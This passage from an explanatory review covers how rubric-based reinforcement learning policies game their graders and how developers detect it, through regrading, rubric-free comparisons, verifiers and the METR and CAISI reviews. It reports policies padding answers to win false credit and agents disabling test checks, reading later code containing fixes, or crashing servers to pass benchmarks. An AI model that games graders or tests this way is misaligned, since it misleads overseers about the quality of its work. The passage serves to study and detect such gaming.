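The weights add up to 15. The unanimous rule counts the criteria weighing 4 and 2, so the exploitation rate is 6/15, or 40%. A majority rule also counts the criterion weighing 3, which raises the rate to 9/15, or 60%.

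The unanimous rate cannot exceed the majority rate, because whenever all three panel members reject a criterion, at least two do. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the unanimous rate as a lower bound, but the comparison of voting rules showed that it can still overstate undeserved credit if the members share mistakes.

The policy writes new answers at every checkpoint, so a criterion can pass, fail and pass again by chance, and each return to passing counts as a new credit. So even a policy that has stopped learning will have an exploitation rate above zero if its grader makes mistakes.

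The rate can also rise when the policy isn't gaining false credit any faster. Suppose that early in training a policy gains new credits with a total weight of 100, of which 40 is false, so the rate is 40%. Later, with few real improvements left, it gains 60, of which 40 is again false, and the rate is 67%. The rate rose only because deserved credit fell from 60 to 20. A developer needs the totals as well as the rate to distinguish this from a rise in false credit.

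### Four training runs with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the check on four training runs, two in medicine and two in science. They took questions from four public collections and paired them with rubrics from RubricHub, a large set that language models helped to write. The medical data had 12,519 training prompts and 1,391 test prompts, and the science data had 19,806 and 2,201. Every run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Within each subject, the two runs differed only in the first grader: one used the weak GPT-4o-mini and the other used the strong GPT-OSS-120B.

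| Subject | First grader | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, the proxy score rose steeply in both subjects, but the reference score soon stopped rising with it. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then was 0.36 at step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then was 0.35 at the same steps. With the strong grader, the proxy and reference scores rose together.

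The starting levels could reflect ordinary grading error rather than gaming by the policies. In the comparison of candidate graders, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the panel accepts about 25 criteria in 100, as the first reference score suggests, GPT-4o-mini would accept about 28 or 29, and 10 of those would be false credits. That share, 36%, is close to the 39% at the start of the medical run. The same calculation gives 18% for GPT-OSS-120B, in the middle of its range. These are rough estimates, because the error rates come from other prompts and a majority vote. They suggest that in medicine the rise from 39% to 65% is the sign of gaming, and that a steady 15% to 21% could be ordinary error. In science with the weak grader, ordinary error would account for only about 44%, well below the 63% at the start.

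Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a strong grader reduces gaming but does not eliminate it, because the panel kept rejecting some of the new credits. But some of those rejections may be the panel's own mistakes. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did.

To test whether a small policy is more likely to pad its answers, the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies reached higher reference scores, but their exploitation rates still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as the small policy's had.

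The researchers also tested both medical policies on HealthBench, which includes HealthBench-Hard. GPT-4.1, which was neither a first grader nor a panel member, scored answers to the same 1,000 prompts every 50 steps.

| Training step | Policy trained with GPT-4o-mini | Policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

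The first policy peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but the scores they list give 19%.) The second policy kept almost all of its gain. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as both original graders, so it may share some of their leniency. That would tend to hide a decline, so the decline in its scores is more convincing.

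The comparison used only two first graders and did each of the four runs once, so it can't establish that a more accurate grader always trains a better policy. Plesner and colleagues found a weaker connection between grader accuracy and policy quality when they trained Qwen3 policies with up to 12 different first graders and had three strong models from different companies score the results. On hard HealthBench prompts, Gemma 4 26B agreed with those strong models at an F1 of 0.76 and produced one of the best policies. Qwen3 8B had about the same F1, but when it graded its own training, the policy ended up scoring lower than it had before training.

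Plesner and colleagues did not measure false credit, so their results don't show whether the successful policies also gamed their graders. But their results, like those of Liu and colleagues, do show that a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't fully predict how training will turn out. This is a reason to keep regrading while the policy changes.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), from a separate group, found growing false credit with other models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, as the training grader. A grader from Doubao-mini's family and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged the answers on HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that weren't used in training. The share of criteria that the related grader accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward.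 Both graders scored the answers lower after training, but the related grader's scores fell less, so a developer who used only that grader would have underestimated the damage.

### What the first graders got wrong

Comparing individual verdicts also shows what kinds of mistakes led the first grader to give false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 new credits that the panel had unanimously rejected across the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the graders' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the first grader was wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into six types, and a smaller model assigned each case to a type.

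The table illustrates the types with shortened criteria from a RubricHub rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. The answers are invented.

| Type of mistake | Share | What the criterion requires | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several required points is missing | 32.9% | Less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7 | "It becomes less common after age 5." |
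| The list is too short | 3.1% | A numbered list of at least three anatomical factors | A numbered list of two factors |
| The claim is only implied | 17.9% | Most cases occur between ages 2 and 3 | "Toddlers are affected most often." |
| The reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | Cases decline after about age 5 because ligaments and bones develop | "Cases decline after about age 5." |
| A related idea replaces the required one | 8.3% | Names the injury as a partial dislocation of the radial head | "This is a fracture near the elbow." |
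| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | Children are at risk from about 6 months to 5 or 6 years | "A child's age affects the risk." |

The first two types, together 36.0% of the total, are cases where an answer meets only part of a compound criterion. Treating implicit content as explicit accounts for another 34.6%, and imprecise matching for 29.4%.

The most common type is surprising because every grader's prompt included an instruction to reject any criterion that was not fully met. The first graders broke that instruction in about a third of these cases, so adding a similar warning may not help much.

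Training produced more false credits, but the share of each type barely changed during training or between subjects. A developer who reads a sample of false credits early in a run can therefore expect to see much the same types later, although a policy could still develop new tricks within a type. The classification depends on one model, GPT-5.4, to explain each case. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements in which it had itself rejected the criterion.

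### When the two scores move in opposite directions

The reference scores in Mahmoud and colleagues' study mostly levelled off, but Yang and colleagues found clearer declines. They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub data, with GPT-4o-mini as the first grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench-Hard and the science policies on 368 held-out research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark.

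In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, the proxy and reference scores rose together at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The score gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak, to roughly 46% at step 600.

The table shows all six runs without the paper's proposed remedy, which leaves random criteria out of the reward.

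| Subject | Policy size (parameters) | Highest reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | Average score gap, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 46.9 points |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.0 points |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | 4 billion | 63.2% | 41.6% | 46.6 points |
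| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3% | 34.4% | 48.1 points |

Every policy's score declined after its peak. Each peak is the highest of about 30 readings, so chance makes it somewhat too high. This bias matters for the medical declines of three to five points, each from a single run, but it can't explain the science declines of 16 to 22 points.

When the two graders disagreed on a criterion, the first was almost always the one that accepted it. At step 600 of the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the first grader accepted 87.7% of the criteria with positive weights and the second accepted 48.7%. The first accepted and the second rejected 41.5% of the criteria (the overclaim fraction), while the reverse happened for 2.5% (the underclaim fraction). The second grader therefore rejected 47% of the criteria that the first had accepted. In science, the underclaim fraction was only 0.1%.

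If the second grader is stricter than the first, their disagreement would be one-sided even without gaming. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only changes in the gap between the graders, not its size. They argue that a fixed bias in either grader shifts that grader's whole curve by a constant amount, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

A formula from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to test this argument. It treats a grader's score as the true quality of the answer, plus a bias that depends on the answer, plus random noise. In this model, reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias. Applied to two graders, the true quality cancels out and the noise averages to roughly zero, which leaves:

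$$G(t)\approx \bar B_1(t)-\bar B_2(t)$$

Here $\bar B_1(t)$ and $\bar B_2(t)$ are the average biases of the first and second graders on the answers at step $t$. If both are constant, the gap is constant too, so Yang and colleagues are right about constant bias.

A grader's bias can also be proportional. Suppose quality rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the first grader scores it correctly, and the second (the reference grader) always gives half the correct score. The reference score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the gap between the two scores widens from 0.1 to 0.3 without any gaming. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking while both scores are rising. The declines in the reference score after the peak are much stronger evidence, because a proportional bias can't make that score fall while quality improves.

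The argument is weakest when a grader's tendencies stay the same but the answers change. Suppose the second grader tends to overlook advice that comes late in a long answer. Its bias is small while answers are short, but if training makes them longer, the grader misses more of what they contain, and the reference score can fall even though the answers are no less accurate or complete. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold if the second grader's bias is constant, but not if it changes with the policy's answers.

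They therefore looked at the answers themselves. Late in training, the policies wrote mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. This supports the view that the first grader was giving undeserved credit. Every late answer in the largest science run also reached the maximum length. Readers would find such answers worse, but a second grader might also start to miss things in answers that long.

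*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes length a less likely explanation, at least in medicine. Answers became four times as long during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the physicians' criteria fell by more than half. Shortening the answers by 42% did not change the score. The experiment used a different policy and second grader from Yang and colleagues' science run, so length could still be the explanation there.

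A developer can test for this problem by padding answers from early in training with irrelevant text until they are as long as the late ones, then having the second grader score them again. If the reference score falls about as much as it did during training, the second grader's handling of length could explain the decline. If the score hardly changes, length alone probably can't explain it.

### When the second grader gets new answers

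Developers can also regrade an agent's work when they revise its instructions instead of training it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on software for rubric-based grading, describes an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B that wrote peer reviews of 10 scientific papers. Gemini-3-Flash graded the reviews against 10 criteria. The researchers gave the agent a vague one-line instruction, turned the criteria it failed into feedback, and had a language model use that feedback to write better instructions. They also tested instructions written by an expert.

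GPT-5.4-mini then served as a second grader. The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Instructions | First grader, Gemini-3-Flash | Second grader, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, one line | 0.47 (0.44–0.51) | 0.58 (0.52–0.63) |
| Revised after feedback | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) |
| Prepared by an expert | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.78 (0.74–0.83) |

Both graders scored the revised instructions well above the vague ones, but the gain was 0.38 with the first grader and only 0.16 with the second. The revised instructions also scored 0.03 higher than the expert's with the first grader but 0.04 lower with the second. This is consistent with some of the gain having come from tailoring the reviews to Gemini-3-Flash.

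The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the agent wrote new reviews for the second grader, GPT-5.4-mini. Rao and Callison-Burch say that their design can't isolate the effect of the grader, since the reviews changed too. They add that the intervals for the revised and expert instructions overlap under both graders, and that they did not test whether either set of instructions was better. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated reviews of the same 10 papers as independent.

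The same paper includes a reinforcement learning run with a similar problem. The run trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Gemini-3-Flash as the first grader and tested it on 81 prompts. The average score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795, at the best of ten checkpoints. When the untrained and trained models wrote new answers for a second grader, GPT-5.4-mini, the rise was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. The number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 under the first grader but only from 25 to 26 under the second.

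Choosing the best checkpoint on the same 81 prompts probably inflated the first result, and generating new answers added random variation to the second. Having GPT-5.4-mini grade the saved answers instead would have removed that variation. Any difference between the two gains would then have come from the graders, and the researchers could have traced it to individual criteria.

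## Comparing answers without the rubric

Regrading answers against the same rubric can't reveal a gap in the rubric, because both graders' scores leave out whatever the rubric omits. Even a second grader that never made a mistake would rank the tick answer with the false claim about Lyme disease above the plain one.

### How to run the comparison

A rubric-free comparison asks which of two answers is better, without showing the grader the rubric. It has four steps:

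1. Choose prompts that were not used in training, and collect one answer to each from before optimization and one from after.
2. Show a grader the question and both answers in random order, without the rubric or any sign of which answer is which.
3. Ask for a rating of each answer on several named qualities, and for an overall judgement.
4. Count how often the grader prefers each version, and average the ratings.

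The order matters because many graders favour whichever answer comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found this bias when comparing language models' verdicts with human preferences in seven languages. Randomising the order stops the bias from helping one version overall. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results also evens it out within each pair, but takes twice as many comparisons.

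Mahmoud and colleagues used both orders, with their panel of three as graders. Each grader rated completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety from 1 to 7, then gave an overall score that did not have to be the average of the others. The prompt defined the scores. For factual correctness, 7 meant no detectable errors, 5 meant one or two false claims, 3 meant three or four, and 1 meant five or more.

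The separate ratings help people decide what to do next. If the rating for factual correctness falls, someone can look up the claims, but if only the rating for conciseness falls, the disagreement may be about taste.

### Winning with the rubric and losing without it

Mahmoud and colleagues applied this comparison to the medical policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, their strong first grader. This policy's proxy and reference scores had risen together, so regrading had given little cause for concern. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of 500 prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the base model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without it. The same three models judged both times, so a change of grader can't explain the reversal.

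| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved, and it is also the one that a list of required points rewards most directly.

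The disagreements were almost all in the same direction. On 432 prompts, the panel had a majority preference both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, it preferred the trained policy's answer with the rubric and the base model's answer without it. The reverse happened on only eight. If the rubric-free verdicts were just noisy, these two counts would be much closer.

Overall quality fell in the other three runs too:

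| Subject | First grader | Growth in answer length | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The third row differs slightly from the −1.02 above, probably because GPT-5.4 alone rated the answers when the researchers compared runs. The stronger first grader more than halved the decline in both subjects but did not eliminate it. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its base model. The researchers trained each policy only once, so some of the differences between rows could be due to chance.

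The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. On the 718 prompts where the panel had a majority preference both with and without the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 68% with the rubric and the base model on 57% without it. Overall quality fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults. But that weighting can't explain why the judgments made without the rubric were milder, because those graders never saw the rubrics and the policy was the same. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers to these prompts grew only 1.7 times longer.

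### Longer answers and false claims

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points during training. Both the total number of claims and the number of false claims rose.

They then tested whether these increases went along with success on presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something and carry most of the weight in these rubrics. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, because hard questions tend to produce answers that meet fewer criteria and contain more errors. Pooling answers across prompts could therefore make it look as if meeting criteria protects against errors.

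| Correlation with success on presence criteria | Value |
|---|---|
| Answer length | +0.53 |
| Total number of claims | +0.44 |
| Number of false claims | +0.20 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 |

When the policy met more presence criteria, it tended to make more false claims, but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed. It seems to have made more mistakes because it made more claims. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the rubric caused the extra claims.

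This affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. Suppose a short answer makes 15 claims, one of them false, and a long answer makes 45 claims, three of them false. Their error rates are the same, but on the scale in the grading prompt the short answer gets a 5 and the long one a 3. Three false claims are worse than one for a patient who reads the whole answer and can't tell which parts are wrong, but the error rate may matter more to a specialist who only wants a list of possibilities.

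### When the graders have tastes of their own

A rubric-free grader could prefer the base model's answers just because they are shorter. This objection is hard to dismiss because, in the grading prompt, the researchers asked the graders to consider conciseness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a developer who valued coverage more could write a different prompt and might get a different verdict.

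The opposite bias is more common. Ten of the 12 models that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured the longer answer more often than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality with two tests. In one, a grader compares an answer with a version that is longer but no better. In the other, it compares a complete answer with a truncated one. In the first test, two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the longer versions, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly favoured the shorter versions, with a score of −0.12. In the second test, all four usually preferred the complete answer.

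A general preference for short answers therefore probably doesn't explain the result in medicine, although the wording of the prompt may have created such a preference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much results can depend on the choice of grader. It includes rubric-free comparisons of Qwen3-4B before and after rubric training in four subjects. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each grader preferred the untrained model.

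| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one, so a developer using only one grader would conclude either that training had worked or that it had done harm, depending on the grader. In medicine, both graders preferred the untrained model, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure varied considerably between repeated training runs. In writing, both preferred the trained model, so a rubric-trained model doesn't always lose when answers are compared without the rubric.

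When a preference between two answers is disputed, the most useful check is to look up the factual claims in both, because their truth doesn't depend on the grader's taste. A developer should report both the number and the share of false claims, since one can rise while the other falls.

Agreement between graders from different companies is weaker evidence, but it makes one model's quirks a less likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues' three graders preferred the base model on 73.0%, 72.4% and 68.0% of prompts. Each rated completeness as improved and factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality as worse. But all three used the same prompt, so its wording could have given them a shared preference. Repeating the comparison without the prompt's question about conciseness and its warning about long lists would test this.

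Length controls show how much of a preference depends on length. A statistical version estimates how length and formatting affect a grader's choices, then predicts how often each model would win if the answers were alike in both. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) gives an example with versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on pairs of better and worse answers. A version trained on preferences from Skywork, a learned reward model, won 55.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, but correcting for style lowered its win rate by 4.8 percentage points. The same correction raised the win rate of a version trained on rubric-labelled preferences by 2.8 points, to 57.0%. Some of the Skywork version's success therefore appears to have come from its style, while a rubric that rewarded clarity and conciseness avoided this problem.

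A developer can also edit the answers, for example by cutting the trained policy's answers to the length of the base model's, and then repeat the comparison. Neither kind of control shows whether a long answer is good. If urgent advice comes after two thousand characters of background, the length is part of the harm, and correcting for length hides that harm.

In the table of four runs, length alone doesn't predict the size of the decline in quality. The science policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lengthened its answers less than the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B (2.4 times against 2.8), yet it lost more overall quality (1.65 points against 0.95). This comparison is rough because the subjects differ.

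Expert readers are the best judges when answers are compared without the rubric. Model graders are an imperfect substitute, at least on evidence from somewhat older models. Across the five qualities that Mikhailov and colleagues studied, their best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for always giving the most common verdict. Graders also wrote explanations that fitted their own verdicts even when people disagreed, so a persuasive explanation is little evidence that a preference is right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts only on individual criteria, so the panel's overall preferences remain untested against experts.

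### Criteria kept out of the optimization

Graders can also score the answers on criteria outside the rubric that the policy was never optimized for. Unlike an overall preference, a failed criterion identifies a particular fault.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grades medical answers from Qwen3-4B on two sets of criteria: detailed, prompt-specific criteria like those in the training rubrics, and criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. Training raised the score on the detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both sets, so the scores must have moved in opposite directions because the criteria differ. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'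 criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

A high score on withheld criteria can also mislead. The untrained model scored 54.1 partly because its cautious answers avoided the mistakes the physicians cared about, but those answers left most of the detailed requirements unmet. A developer who looked only at the withheld criteria might prefer a policy that says very little.

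The source of the withheld criteria also matters. Withholding a random part of each training rubric shows whether the policy has improved on points it wasn't rewarded for, but those criteria have the same author as the rest of the rubric and probably the same omissions. If the developer in the tick example had withheld the criterion about naming a disease, the final answer would still have passed it despite the false claim. Criteria that other people wrote for another purpose are more likely to cover what the training rubric missed.

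Withholding criteria from training doesn't make up for a weak grader. Yang and colleagues didn't use the HealthBench-Hard criteria in training, yet the first grader's score on them kept rising after the second grader's had begun to fall. If the researchers had used only the first grader, they would have seen steady improvement even on these new criteria.

Withheld criteria that are labelled by what they test can also show where quality is being lost. Yang and colleagues compared their largest science policy with one trained the same way, except that the reward left out a random half or so of the criteria at each step. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded both policies at step 600, the ordinary policy met 41.9% of the criteria that required comparisons, and the other policy met 55.9%. For criteria that required examples, the figures were much closer, at 59.5% and 63.4%. The ordinary policy seems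 to have kept up the easier kind of content while giving too little analysis.

### Review by people who would use the work

People who would have to use a piece of work can judge it as a whole, including whether it meets requirements that nobody thought to write down. METR has compared such reviews of software with automatic scores from tests. Tests are not rubrics, but they can also omit things that matter.

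METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it never saw, in 38% of attempts, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, they judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one did not work correctly. METR estimated that the passing patches needed 26 minutes of repair on average. The staff were not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls these estimates very rough.

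In a larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI agents. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved 68% of the human-written patches. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a 34% approval rate would become an adjusted score of 50%.

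After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise after a review. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025.

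These reviews show how much a score can omit, but they don't show that agents learned to exploit the omission. METR found that the test scores rose faster over time than the maintainers' approval, which could happen if developers were optimizing for the tests. But METR considers this evidence weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when it included only the models that led the field at their release.

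To detect gaming with this kind of review, a developer would give the reviewers work from before and after optimization, without saying which is which. Mixing in human work that users have already accepted is worth the extra effort. Without the 68% baseline, METR would have blamed the agents for the reviewers' ordinary strictness and put the difference between the tests and the maintainers at about 35 points instead of 24.

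### Reading the two results together

Same-rubric regrading and rubric-free comparison can agree or disagree in four ways. The readings below assume that the first grader's score rose during optimization.

| Same rubric, second grader | Without the rubric | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms most of the gain | Prefers the newer answers | Real improvement, unless the graders share a mistake | Have people read a sample |
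| Confirms most of the gain | Prefers the older answers | Rubric gap, or a grader's taste | Check claims and length, then revise the rubric if the fault is real |
| Rejects much of the gain | Prefers the newer answers | Grader failure alongside real improvement, or a rubric-free grader swayed by style | Inspect the false credits and control for length |
| Rejects much of the gain | Prefers the older answers | Grader failure, possibly with a rubric gap as well | Replace the first grader, retrain and repeat both checks |

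## Asking a grader to look for gaming directly

Regrading and rubric-free comparison both detect gaming indirectly, from a difference between verdicts. A developer can also show a second grader a high-scoring answer and ask directly whether it earned its score or gamed the rubric. Researchers call a grader with this task a reviewer, a monitor or a verifier.

Asking a grader whether an answer earned its credit helps most when a criterion is loosely worded. For example, a muddled answer might meet "well-organized" by opening with a bulleted summary, but the grader can point out that the summary doesn't match the text below it. The grader can also flag faults that no criterion covers, such as an invented citation.

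The drawback is that the standard is vaguer. Checking whether an answer mentions a rash and a fever is straightforward, but deciding whether it "earned" its score depends on what the reviewer counts as gaming. The reviewer's instructions and evidence therefore strongly affect the verdict.

### What the reviewer needs to see

For a written answer, the reviewer needs the question, the answer and the rubric. A good reference answer also helps, because without one the reviewer can't easily tell whether three headings and a table are normal for the question or only there to impress.

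To detect reward hacking by an agent, a grader needs to see more than the finished work. Two agents may report the same accuracy for a machine-learning model, one because it trained a better model and the other because it copied the test labels. Li and colleagues, who built a set of labelled agent runs called HackBench, therefore argue that reviewers have to judge reward hacking from the record of the agent's actions rather than from the reward alone.

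Even that record may be too little. In a test in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model read the task, the transcript and the outcome of 40 agent runs and decided whether each involved reward hacking. Over three trials, it was right 36.4% of the time on average. By majority vote of the trials, it missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones. A coin toss would be right half the time, although with only 40 runs some of the shortfall could be bad luck. The labels in that study drew on further evidence about the evaluation itself:

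| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Transcript | What the agent attempted |
| The grader's source code | Which attempts could affect the score |
| Record of the outcome | Whether an attempt did affect the score |
| Build and configuration of the environment | Whether the environment offered the opportunity |

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, gives its reviewers more information. They see which files the agent read and wrote, its calls to the evaluator, its final program, its written results and recomputed scores. The two reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, first decide whether the improvement was genuine and cite their evidence. They name the mechanism only if they call it reward hacking. GPT-5.4 was also one of the agents in the study, so it sometimes reviewed its own work.

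### A verifier for answers that scored well

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, use a verifier to find out how easily a rubric can be gamed. Their criteria apply to many different prompts (one requires an answer to base its claims on evidence), and the first grader scores each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it as met or unmet. The test has three steps:

1. An attacking model writes an answer meant to score well on one criterion while violating its purpose.
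2. The first grader, DeepSeek-V3, scores the answer on that criterion.
3. If the score is 7 or more, the verifier, Mistral-Large-3, labels the answer as exploiting or genuine.

The three models come from different companies. The verifier doesn't see the first grader's reasoning or exact score, though its prompt does reveal that the score was at least 7. It sees the user's prompt, the answer, a good reference answer and the criterion. (Roy and colleagues describe the verifier in one place as blind to the criterion, but the prompt they print includes it.)

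The prompt lists nine red flags, and any one is enough for a verdict of exploiting. They include invented citations, made-up personal stories, elaborate formatting around thin content, and a formal framework in reply to a casual question. Vagueness counts only if the whole answer is vague and avoids checkable claims. The verifier should accept a sincere attempt even if it contains errors. The prompt also distinguishes gaming from cases where the first grader scored a mediocre answer too highly.

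That last instruction limits what the verifier can find. In the tick answer, the first grader gave false credit for the vague sentence about staying attentive to one's health. The rest of the answer is sound, so a verifier following this prompt would probably call it genuine. Regrading against the criterion would catch the mistake. A policy that collects many small undeserved credits could pass this kind of review while its false credit keeps growing.

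To test the verifier, three people independently labelled 42 answers that had scored at least 7. The attacking model had written 25 of them, and the other 17 were ordinary answers. The majority label counted as correct.

| | People said exploiting | People said genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier said exploiting | 16 | 6 |
| Verifier said genuine | 3 | 17 |

When the verifier flagged an answer as exploiting, it was right 73% of the time (precision), and it flagged 84% of the exploiting answers (recall). With so few answers, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 52% to 87% for precision and 62% to 94% for recall. Most of the six false alarms were borderline answers that were technically correct but suspicious in style.

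People had labelled 19 of the 42 answers as exploiting, a much higher share than a developer may see in practice. If only 50 of 1,000 high-scoring answers were exploiting, a verifier with the same error rates would flag 42 of those and about 248 of the 950 genuine ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right. A verifier like this is better suited to choosing answers for people to read than to lowering scores automatically.

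The people labelled six of the attacking model's answers as genuine because they were good answers. The attacking model also wrote all 19 exploiting answers, so the test doesn't show how well the verifier recognises habits a policy has learned from its reward, which may be subtler than a deliberate attack.

Roy and colleagues used the verifier to calculate what they call the verified fool rate:

$$\text{VFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i\,v_i$$

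Here $N$ is the number of attacks, $h_i$ is 1 if attack $i$ scores at least 7, and $v_i$ is 1 if the verifier labels it as exploiting. They made 500 attacks on each criterion. The rubrics they generated had an average rate of 46.4% before they revised the wording to lower it.

Agreement between graders did not ensure that few attacks would succeed. For one set of three criteria, three models agreed closely when they scored ordinary answers (0.805 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but 68.7% of the attacks on that set succeeded, the highest rate Roy and colleagues report for any set.

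### Reviewing the record of an agent's actions

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had language models search the transcripts of its past agent tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that makes the measurement less valid. They divide it into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

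| Benchmark | What decides success | What agents did | Kind of cheating | Share of runs, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A secret string that the agent must find | Searched the internet for published solutions | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests | Read later versions of the code, which contained the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests | Disabled checks or added code that only served the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
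| CVE-Bench (internal version) | The state of a target server | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

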